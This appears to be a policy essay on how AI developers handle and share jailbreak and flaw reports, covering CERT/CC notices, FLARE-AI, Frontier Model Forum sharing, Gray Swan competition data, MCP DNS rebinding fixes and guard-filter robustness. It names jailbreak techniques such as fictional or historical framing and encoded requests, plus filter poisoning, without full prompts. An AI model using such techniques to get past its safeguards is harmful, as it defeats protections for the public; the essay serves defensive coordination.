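Reports of universal jailbreaks are easier to sort than most, because a company can test the submitted text on a standard set of requests. If an automatic test removed 900 of the 1,000 reports without losing a serious one, the work would fall to 50 hours. Experts would still have to judge whether an answer about a pathogen was accurate and dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria in enough detail for these experts to apply them. Researchers could then also discard weak findings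 before sending them. The work of reviewing reports therefore justifies a high threshold, but it doesn't justify excluding every jailbreak.

Companies also have reason to exclude trivial cases. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, since replaced by its AI bounty, excluded harmful questions whose answers were already online. OpenAI also excludes rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. Neither exclusion would apply to the hypothetical researcher's jailbreak if it gave reliable help that people couldn't get elsewhere.

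### What a company gains by staying quiet

When a company answers a report of a flaw, it creates evidence that it knew about the flaw. If someone later uses the flaw to cause harm, the victims may sue the company for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Passing a report to a rival would create another such record and give the rival knowledge it might not want.

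The evidence cited for companies' concern about liability is OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm involving the most advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism, while Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. This doesn't show that any company ignored a report for legal reasons. An overworked safety team would explain xAI's silence just as well. Ignoring reports is also legally risky, because the sender has a dated copy of the email, which a plaintiff could use to argue that the company was warned.

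Reputation gives companies a more direct reason to keep reports private. Suppose Alder accepts jailbreak reports and announces that it fixed 12 flaws last year, while Birch has no way to receive reports and announces nothing. Customers may conclude that Birch's model is safer, although Birch may have the same flaws without knowing it. Developers like to advertise how well their models resist outside testing, so the first to publish honest figures could look worst. If all of them had to publish, Alder would no longer have this disadvantage.

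Competition also discourages sharing. If Alder tells Birch about a jailbreak, Alder's staff do the work and may reveal how its filters operate, while most of the benefit goes to Birch and the public. Alder does benefit if its report helps prevent a disaster involving Birch's model that could bring restrictions on the whole industry. But that benefit is uncertain and shared with every other developer, so each has a reason to leave the reporting to someone else.

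Outside pressure can make a company more open about flaws in its models. Anthropic opened its program for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the government intervened. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, though the program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic treats cyberattacks more openly than biological and chemical weapons because of government pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports their inference, but Anthropic could also have a safety reason, since defenders can patch a software flaw that a model exposes but have no equivalent remedy for a published weapon recipe.

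### Three proposals from 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others from AI research, law, security and policy, argues that companies can't find every flaw through their own testing, and that outside reports of transferable flaws need to reach every company affected. The test results on transfer support this mainly for attacks that beat resistant models. Sending every developer reports of all other attacks would make sorting reports even harder.

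Their first proposal is a standard flaw report. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the researcher records the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the company policy it violates. If the flaw appears only in some answers, the researcher should also record how often. This would supply some of the details that Google wants from its feedback button. A standard form also makes it easier to tell a second company, because the researcher can repeat the test on that company's model and change only a few entries in the report.

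The second proposal is for developers to run reporting programs that cover safety as well as security, and to protect the people who use them. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which testers often need. Longpre and Appel want companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's published rules. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. But if a policy excludes jailbreaks, a safe harbor that covers only research within the policy may not protect someone testing them.

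The third proposal is a central body that would pass each report to everyone affected. Only this one deals directly with reports that stop at one company. Better forms and stronger legal protection would help the researcher reach OpenAI, but Google still wouldn't hear about the flaw unless the researcher or OpenAI told it.

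## Which channels carry flaw reports between companies?

Software already has a central body much like the one that *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed for AI. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the affected companies and then publishes a notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC has also handled jailbreaks. Since 2025, companies, researchers and governments have set up other channels.

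| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Affected companies, then the public | Flaws in any product |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations the reporter selects | Any AI flaw or incident |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | The other members | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Anyone | Anthropic | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
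| Gray Swan's competition | Contestants | Developers and two government institutes | Prompt injections that worked |
| Incident-reporting laws | AI companies | A government authority | Serious incidents |
| Gold Eagle | Companies and US agencies | Software makers and operators | Software flaws found with AI |

The laws are the only compulsory channel, and they require just a report. Reporting a flaw through the other channels is voluntary, and those who receive a report don't have to fix the flaw.

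### Eight chatbots and one reply

CERT/CC's notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. The first relied on a fictional scenario, and the second on questions about how the chatbot should not answer. The notice lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral as affected by the first, and all of these except Meta AI as affected by the second.

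| Company | Date CERT/CC told it | Days before publication | Statement on record | Status for the first jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, 27 March | Not affected |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No | Unknown |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | No | Unknown |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | None on record | None on record | No | No entry |

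CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek's status as "not affected", which contradicts the list of affected services. In its statement, DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC may have recorded that status because DeepSeek did not regard a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

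CERT/CC also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It didn't name them, and DeepSeek's is the only statement on record. Other companies may have replied privately. The notice is good evidence that CERT/CC warned seven companies, which few researchers could do alone, but it doesn't show that any particular company fixed the flaw.

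CERT/CC also publishes the notice as a file that security software can read. The format has only two statuses, "affected" and "not affected", so it leaves out every company marked "unknown". The file lists only DeepSeek, as "not affected", so a security team relying on it would find no affected products.

An earlier CERT/CC notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), concerned ChatGPT alone. It describes a jailbreak that set the conversation in a historical period. CERT/CC told OpenAI about the jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published the notice 45 days later. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies but then answered it.

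This time CERT/CC named the company, saying that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. But the OpenAI spokesperson it quoted talked only generally about making models safer, and CERT/CC did not report retesting after the fix. OpenAI's entry in the company records is again "unknown" and has no statement, even though the main text quotes one. The blank entries in April are therefore poor evidence that the other companies did nothing.

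Dave Kuszmar reported both the historical jailbreak and the fictional one. Both put a request in an imagined setting, so they arguably belong to the same class. In January, CERT/CC described tests of the historical jailbreak only on ChatGPT and notified only OpenAI. If somebody had tried it on the other chatbots, their developers might have been warned months earlier. A coordinator can notify only the companies it knows to be affected, so somebody has to test each report on other models.

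### One form for every company

CERT/CC also depends on researchers knowing it exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that few AI researchers knew of CERT/CC and similar coordinators. The study compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security coordinators and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but on most of them the reporter identified the model only by name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version and how the user reached it, because the same model may run on a website and inside other companies' products. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which affects how urgently a company has to act.

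Eight of the 12 systems, including ones at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had some provision for sharing or coordination. But Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form for reporting AI flaws, released in July 2026. Suppose a researcher finds that the play trick works on both Alder's and Birch's chatbots. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have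 up to 30.

When the researcher names the two chatbots, the FLARE-AI form selects Alder, Birch and suitable coordinators and databases as recipients. The researcher can change the selection or download the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it doesn't build up a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more.

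At launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a list of intended recipients and a file that the researcher would presumably still have to send. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that didn't commit them to accepting the reports.

The connection to CERT/CC is the most useful part so far. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and an adviser to FLARE-AI, describes the process in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A report enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Specialists review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. McIlvenny expects this to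 allow examination across platforms, which was missing in January 2025.

She also expects CERT/CC to issue CVE IDs. That should work for flaws in a product's ordinary code, but jailbreaks are less likely to qualify under the CVE Program's rules. In April 2025, CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks its own identifying number but no CVE IDs.

The published evidence of FLARE-AI's use comes from trials of early versions, in which security researchers reported real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling, and they leave that to future work. A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and said it depended on developers' willingness to take part.

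### Sharing among six companies

Developers have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and signs that a model has gained a dangerous ability. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a narrow scope, centred on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. A leak of private emails through an image would probably fall outside it.

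Before the agreement, the Forum had tried this with material that members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking flaws, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This is a rare named example of the Forum bringing one developer's findings to its rivals' attention, although those companies could also have read the publication.

Competitors need legal protection to exchange more than that, because sharing can reveal trade secrets and antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on. The Forum therefore restricts how members can use what they receive. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists permitted uses that include testing a company's own models, improving its defences against known attacks, and generating training examples that address known safety gaps. Birch would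 need to do all three with a jailbreak from Alder.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", among other material. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a whole collection is more useful to a rival than the single best attack. The Forum wrote that the information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and in May it credited the sharing with "concrete" improvements. The claim is plausible, but the Forum gave no examples and didn't say how many jailbreaks members had shared or fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether members share a handful each year or thousands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

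The Forum's sharing is also limited to its members, which own five of the eight services in CERT/CC's April notice. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok's developer are not members, and Grok 4.5 had the highest number of universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

An outside researcher can't submit a report to the Forum directly, but a member can pass one on. Under the disclosure policy that Anthropic closed in May 2026, researchers who reported a flaw allowed the company to share the details with third parties as needed to fix it. So a company may be free to warn a rival even when its confidentiality terms stop the researcher from doing so.

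### How a report about Fable 5 reached Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which like Anthropic is a member of the Forum, found a jailbreak that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

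The two published accounts differ on what came before the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, but it also quotes Anthropic describing the supporting evidence as only "verbal". Neither account mentions any role for the Forum. A dated written report with steps to reproduce the jailbreak would have made it much easier to establish what Anthropic knew and when.

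Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new filter. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The new filter protects Fable 5. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant future jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It did not promise to notify other developers, although it offered to contribute tests, tools and advice that the government could apply across the industry. In this case other developers may have had little to fix, because Anthropic found that weaker models could already produce the same results.

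The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards could help a reporting channel work, but it isn't a channel itself. If one company sent another a jailbreak graded "critical", the recipient's staff would know to read it first. They would still have to grade it again on their own model, because the same jailbreak could be critical on a very capable model and harmless on a weak one. The grade can also rise if the jailbreak becomes public.

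Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 opened at the same time. Reports go only to Anthropic, so researchers have to tell any other companies themselves. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praised the program's openness in August but gave no figures for its use.

### Who gets the attacks from a competition

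Public competitions produce large collections of attacks, and their organisers decide who may see them. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the complete data on attacks against its own models and against models with public weights. The AI security institutes of the British and US governments received all the data, while the public received only a small set of attacks on Qwen.

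Under these terms, Anthropic would receive the attacks that contestants made for Claude, and OpenAI would not. Every developer received the attacks on models with public weights, but attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 were generally more likely to work on other companies' models.

The loss may be smaller than it seems. The organisers tried a selection of the attacks on all the models, and the terms don't make clear whether OpenAI also receives the Claude attacks that beat its own models in those tests. The organisers offer to run the full set on request, so a company could learn how often the attacks succeed even if it can't read them, but it would have fewer examples for training a fix.

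The rule probably makes developers more willing to take part, since few would want to help pay for a competition that gave rivals working attacks on their products. The two government institutes are the only recipients outside Gray Swan that can see which attacks work on several companies' models. They could warn each affected company, but under the published terms they receive the data to support research and don't have to warn anyone.

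### Why telling a government doesn't warn a rival

Laws can make companies report incidents, but the reports go to governments. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Both laws define incidents mainly by harm that has already happened.

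Suppose a researcher tells Alder about a jailbreak that unlocks weapons advice, and Alder blocks it before anyone misuses it. Because nobody was harmed, Alder probably has no incident to report, even though the jailbreak still works on Birch's model. If someone does cause harm with it, Alder has to tell the authority, but Birch will hear about it only if the authority passes on a warning. The authority would also need to know that Birch's model has the same flaw, and Alder's report may not include the text needed to test that.

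The Frontier Model Forum draws the same distinction between incident reporting and information sharing. In its May 2026 brief, companies report incidents to an authority to give it oversight, while information sharing takes place among all the participants and aims to prevent harm. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses, such as Alder's blocked jailbreak. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to new reporting duties.

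The Forum's concern is reasonable, although its members would benefit from narrow reporting duties. If Alder were legally required to notify a regulator of every jailbreak it received from Birch, its lawyers might prefer not to receive any. A law could avoid this by exempting reports that a company receives from others, while still requiring it to report harm involving its own products.

FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form that the EU's AI Office or other regulators require, but some of the organisations it sends reports to can forward them to the relevant authorities.

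### What Gold Eagle covers

In July, under an executive order of 2 June, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a US government channel to collect cybersecurity vulnerabilities from government and industry, decide which are most urgent, and speed up repairs. People often describe it as an AI clearinghouse, but the AI is mainly a tool for finding and handling software flaws, and the channel is not a service for reporting jailbreaks.

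Participation in the White House's Gold Eagle initiative is voluntary. The initiative coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At the launch, the government had not explained which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

Gold Eagle works inside VINCE, which also receives reports from FLARE-AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. It helps the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, check AI-generated reports and remove duplicates. People reporting flaws the traditional way should still use VINCE itself, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

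Gold Eagle could still help with some AI products. The flaws behind the image leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot were partly in ordinary code, and one of them has a CVE ID. If someone found a flaw like that with an AI tool, Gold Eagle could handle it like any other software flaw. But if another company made the same mistake in its own code, someone would have to examine that product too.

Companies also want to know whether sharing could get them sued. A 2015 US law on cybersecurity information gives companies that share threat information protection from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. In September, when the law firm Wiley Rein wrote about it, the law was due to expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. The firm advised companies unsure of their protection to consult lawyers and check the contract terms for taking part.

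There is little early evidence of Gold Eagle's effect. The White House wrote in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

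### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle jailbreak reports much as CERT/CC handles reports of software flaws. Researchers who passed an identity check could submit jailbreaks at any time of year. Staff and outside specialists would grade each one on a common scale. They would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, with a limited embargo while the developers worked on fixes. The developers would jointly pay for rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes took.

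Testing each jailbreak on many models would be the main addition to what CERT/CC did in 2025, and it needn't be expensive. Trying a jailbreak on ten models with the 72 requests FAR.AI uses for one type of harm would produce 720 answers. Software could sort most of these, but experts would have to check a sample because automated evaluators miss some successful jailbreaks.

A clearinghouse that tests jailbreaks has to keep working copies of them, which could be stolen. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by storing nothing. The clearinghouse would also depend on developers' funding while publishing figures that might embarrass them. A developer that fixes flaws slowly could refuse to join, and the clearinghouse could then warn it but not force it to respond.

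CNAS would give much of this work to the US government instead. It recommends that two agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reported jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. Government agencies would have steadier funding and could respond more forcefully to a serious threat. But developers in China or Europe might not want a US intelligence agency to hold working attacks on their models. The proposal covers sharing information within the US government and deciding what to publish, but it doesn't explicitly require the agencies to notify every affected developer.

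Either version would need an embargo, and AI tools may make long embargoes less useful. Different groups already report the same flaw to software maintainers within days of each other, and some maintainers have questioned whether flaws found with AI should have an embargo at all. This table gives the chance that at least one other person finds a flaw before the embargo ends. It uses invented rates to show how much the speed of rediscovery matters.

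| Chance that someone else finds it on a given day | 7-day embargo | 45-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 9% | 16% |
| 2% | 13% | 60% | 84% |

A company can take 45 days to fix a flaw with little risk at the slower rate, but at the faster rate somebody else will probably find the flaw before the fix is finished and may not report it.

How often separate teams find the same jailbreak is uncertain. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests. This shows that experts can find some jailbreak quickly, but another team might find a different one. In that case, an embargo on the first would still be useful, although the model would be unsafe in the meantime.

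Shorter embargoes would make it more important to warn all the companies at once. In 2025, CERT/CC told X about the two jailbreaks 33 days after it told the first five companies. If the embargo had lasted 30 days, X would have learned of them from the public notice, at the same time as any attacker who read it.

A few weeks may be enough for a first fix, since Anthropic had its new filter for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the government's order. Retraining a model could take longer. Under its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, Anthropic may extend the deadline when a patch is unusually hard to deploy, and it shortens the deadline when attackers are already using the flaw. A clearinghouse could likewise set a short default embargo for jailbreaks and extend it only for developers that have put a temporary block in place.

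## Which defences can companies share?

If a clearinghouse warned several companies about a flaw, each would still have to build its own fix. Companies could avoid some of that work by sharing safer settings in common code, examples of attacks, ready-made filters or tests.

### Safer defaults in common code

Programmers build many AI products from the same free components. If a component's maintainers make its safest setting the default, products built on it gain the protection when they update, even if their programmers have never heard of the flaw that the setting guards against.

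This has happened with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides such tools, such as access to a folder of files, and it often runs on the user's computer. Through a technique called DNS rebinding, a malicious website could make a visitor's browser send commands to that server, which let the site use any tool the server offered.

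Official toolkits for several programming languages handle the connection so that programmers don't have to write that code themselves. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes the fix released for the Rust toolkit on 9 April 2026. The server now checks the address on each request and by default rejects any request not addressed to the local machine. Programmers who update get the check without writing any code.

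A fix like this can reach most products. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 81.1% used an official toolkit for the connection, and the other 18.9% used their own code. These figures cover the applications, not the servers that had the flaw, but they suggest how widely programmers rely on the toolkits.

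However, the fix did not spread from one language to the next, because the toolkits follow the same specification but have separate code, and each needed its own repair. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) dates the TypeScript flaw to 2 December 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) dates the Go flaw to 1 April 2026, and OSV's *CVE-2026-35568* (2026) dates the Java flaw to 7 April. The Rust entry, published in May, lists the matching flaws in four other toolkits. The Ruby entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026), appeared on 29 July, almost eight months after the first.

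A repaired toolkit doesn't protect every product built on it. Version 1.23.0 of the Python toolkit turned the check on by default, but GitLab notes that programmers who build a server from the toolkit's lower-level parts have to add the setting themselves. Rust programmers can switch the check off.

Many people never turn on optional protections. MCP's specification doesn't require OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, and in *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked it. Some of these servers may have had another kind of login or offered nothing private. The specification also doesn't require a person to approve an AI model's use of a tool, and only 37.2% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied required this approval.

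One reason not to make every protection the default is that doing so can break working products. PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, used to load model files in a way that could run malicious code hidden in them. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that version 2.6 would use a safer loading mode by default, after warnings that began with version 2.4. But *PickleBall* (2025) found that the safer mode can't load every model file people use, so some users have to go back to a riskier method.

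OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* reports that a malicious file could still run code in the safer mode, so everyone who had followed PyTorch's advice was exposed to the same attack.

Streamdown, a component that displays AI-written text, is more permissive. It removes dangerous code by default but allows images from any website, the setting that made the image leak possible. Streamdown's *Security* page advises programmers to tighten this setting for untrusted content, so each product team has to know about the problem and act on it. Blocking outside images by default would probably be better, because programmers would quickly notice a missing picture and could approve its source, but they might not notice a leak.

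### Training a filter on a few attacks

A company that receives attack examples from a rival can use them to train a filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples such a filter needs.

The researchers started with one successful jailbreak of each type. A language model summarised how it worked and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each type. The researchers then trained the filter on these attacks and on harmless requests from real users, to teach it to tell the two apart.

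The study covered six types of jailbreak and three models from different developers. Each model's filter was based on Llama Guard 2, which Meta had released openly. The researchers also kept a variant of each jailbreak type out of the filters' training data. For a jailbreak that disguised requests with a code, for example, the variant used a different code.

After the filter had learned from one example of each type, attacks of the same form succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. When the filter trained only on the original examples, without the generated attacks, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on both. A simpler defence that blocked particular text patterns also stopped most attacks of the known forms, but did much worse on the variants.

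After training, the filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chats, so the filter might wrongly block more requests from other sources. The researchers had also chosen the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated filter and look for a way round it.

Rapid response also requires someone to notice the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough on its own when a single answer could cause serious harm. Rapid response is better suited to harms that build up over many conversations than to weapons advice.

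Later work has developed the idea and exposed a weakness in it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard's success rate fell as low as 12% on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. The study's own filter, which flags unfamiliar inputs and learns from them, blocked every attack after a median of two updates. Anthropic has adopted the Rapid Response framework in its ASL-3 safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The same paper showed that tampering with 1% of the training examples can badly corrupt the framework's filter.

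The best evidence from a working product comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates Sangfor's filter when staff confirm a new threat. The system takes at least 30 examples and expands them into about 4,000, half of them harmless. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced.

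Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The manual process had handled three or four a month, or six to eight in the same time. The results are for Sangfor's own product, judged by Sangfor's standards, and some of the researchers work there, so an independent test could give less favourable results.

Many of the harmless examples closely resemble attacks so that the filter doesn't block a whole subject or style of writing. For example, when a bank noticed that the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling, the system could pair those requests with requests for material that discourages gambling. If Sangfor's customers all receive the same updates, fixing a gap that one bank reports fixes it for the others too.

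None of these studies tested sharing between rivals, though members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks. The obvious danger is that a shared collection leaks. If each of ten companies has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Companies that had already trained their filters on the examples would be partly protected, but companies outside the group would not.

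Sharing fewer examples would limit the damage. A rival still needs the whole range of strong attack templates, but in Peng and colleagues' study, one example of each type gave most of the benefit. A company could therefore send one attack per template and let the recipient generate the rest. The managers of the shared collection would still have to keep it secure and check new examples for tampering.

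### Filters that anyone can download

A small company without the staff to train a filter can download one for free. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such filters on 1,445 prompts. Most came from published collections, and 145 were new. The table shows how often five of the filters correctly blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

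| Filter | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Of these five filters, the one that scored best on published prompts scored worst on new ones. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the published prompts.

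The new prompts also tested something different, because Young wrote them mainly to sound like business or research questions, and some are ambiguous. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's database, and a filter that knows nothing about the company might reasonably allow the request. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The large drops are still good evidence that scores on published prompts are a poor guide to new attacks, but they don't show how much worse a filter would do in practice.

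Filters that catch more attacks often also block more legitimate requests. An older Llama Guard derivative misclassified only 0.6% of harmless prompts but caught just 4.5% of harmful ones. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of harmful prompts but misclassified 8.8% of harmless ones. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly block up to 880 of them.

Setting up a filter also takes some care. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions. Young didn't test OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, because the companies' terms of service restrict this kind of testing.

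Filters for prompt injection have similar problems. Their makers report nearly perfect results on their own tests, according to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that a filter trained only on attacks can learn to treat the vocabulary of attacks as a sign of danger. Such a filter might block a newsletter that warns staff about prompt injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which several filters already in use failed on indirect attacks.

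A defence that works well against one attack may work less well against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) protected an old open model with a filter that cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, with one thirtieth of the computing power, got past the filter 19% of the time.

### Ten filters or one?

If every company uses the same filter, an attack that beats it may work against all of them. Researchers who study automated decisions call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off, because the users make the same mistakes.

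Suppose ten companies face the same 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. Each company has its own filter, which misses 10% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests. The filters make their mistakes independently.

| | Ten separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get past any given company's filter | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that work on at least one company | About 651 | 100 |
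| Attacks that work on all ten | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless requests that any given company blocks | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless requests that all ten block | 0 | 20 |

The safer arrangement depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants weapons advice can try all ten chatbots and needs only one to give it, so the shared filter is better because it leaves 100 working attacks instead of 651. But the shared filter would help someone who wants to steal data from as many people as possible, since one successful prompt injection could work on the customers of all ten companies.

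Separate filters are better for harmless requests. If one company's filter blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse can ask another company's chatbot, but a filter shared by all the companies would block the question on every chatbot.

A shared filter is also easier to repair, because one update fixes it for every company that installs it. It may also be better from the start if ten companies pool their money and examples. If it missed only 4% of the attacks, 40 would work against every company, but each company would face 60 fewer successful attacks than with its own filter. But anyone can download an openly released filter and practise attacking it in private.

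Separate filters often fail on the same prompts. In Young's test, 291 prompts got past at least seven of the ten filters. If each filter had missed harmful prompts at its measured rate but independently of the others, about 140 would have done so. Shared training data or hard or ambiguous prompts could explain some of the excess.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the effect of such overlap. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

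share of attacks that get past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if their misses are identical (ρ = 1). A company that puts its own filter behind a shared one therefore gains something unless both miss exactly the same attacks, but the gain may be much smaller than it expects.

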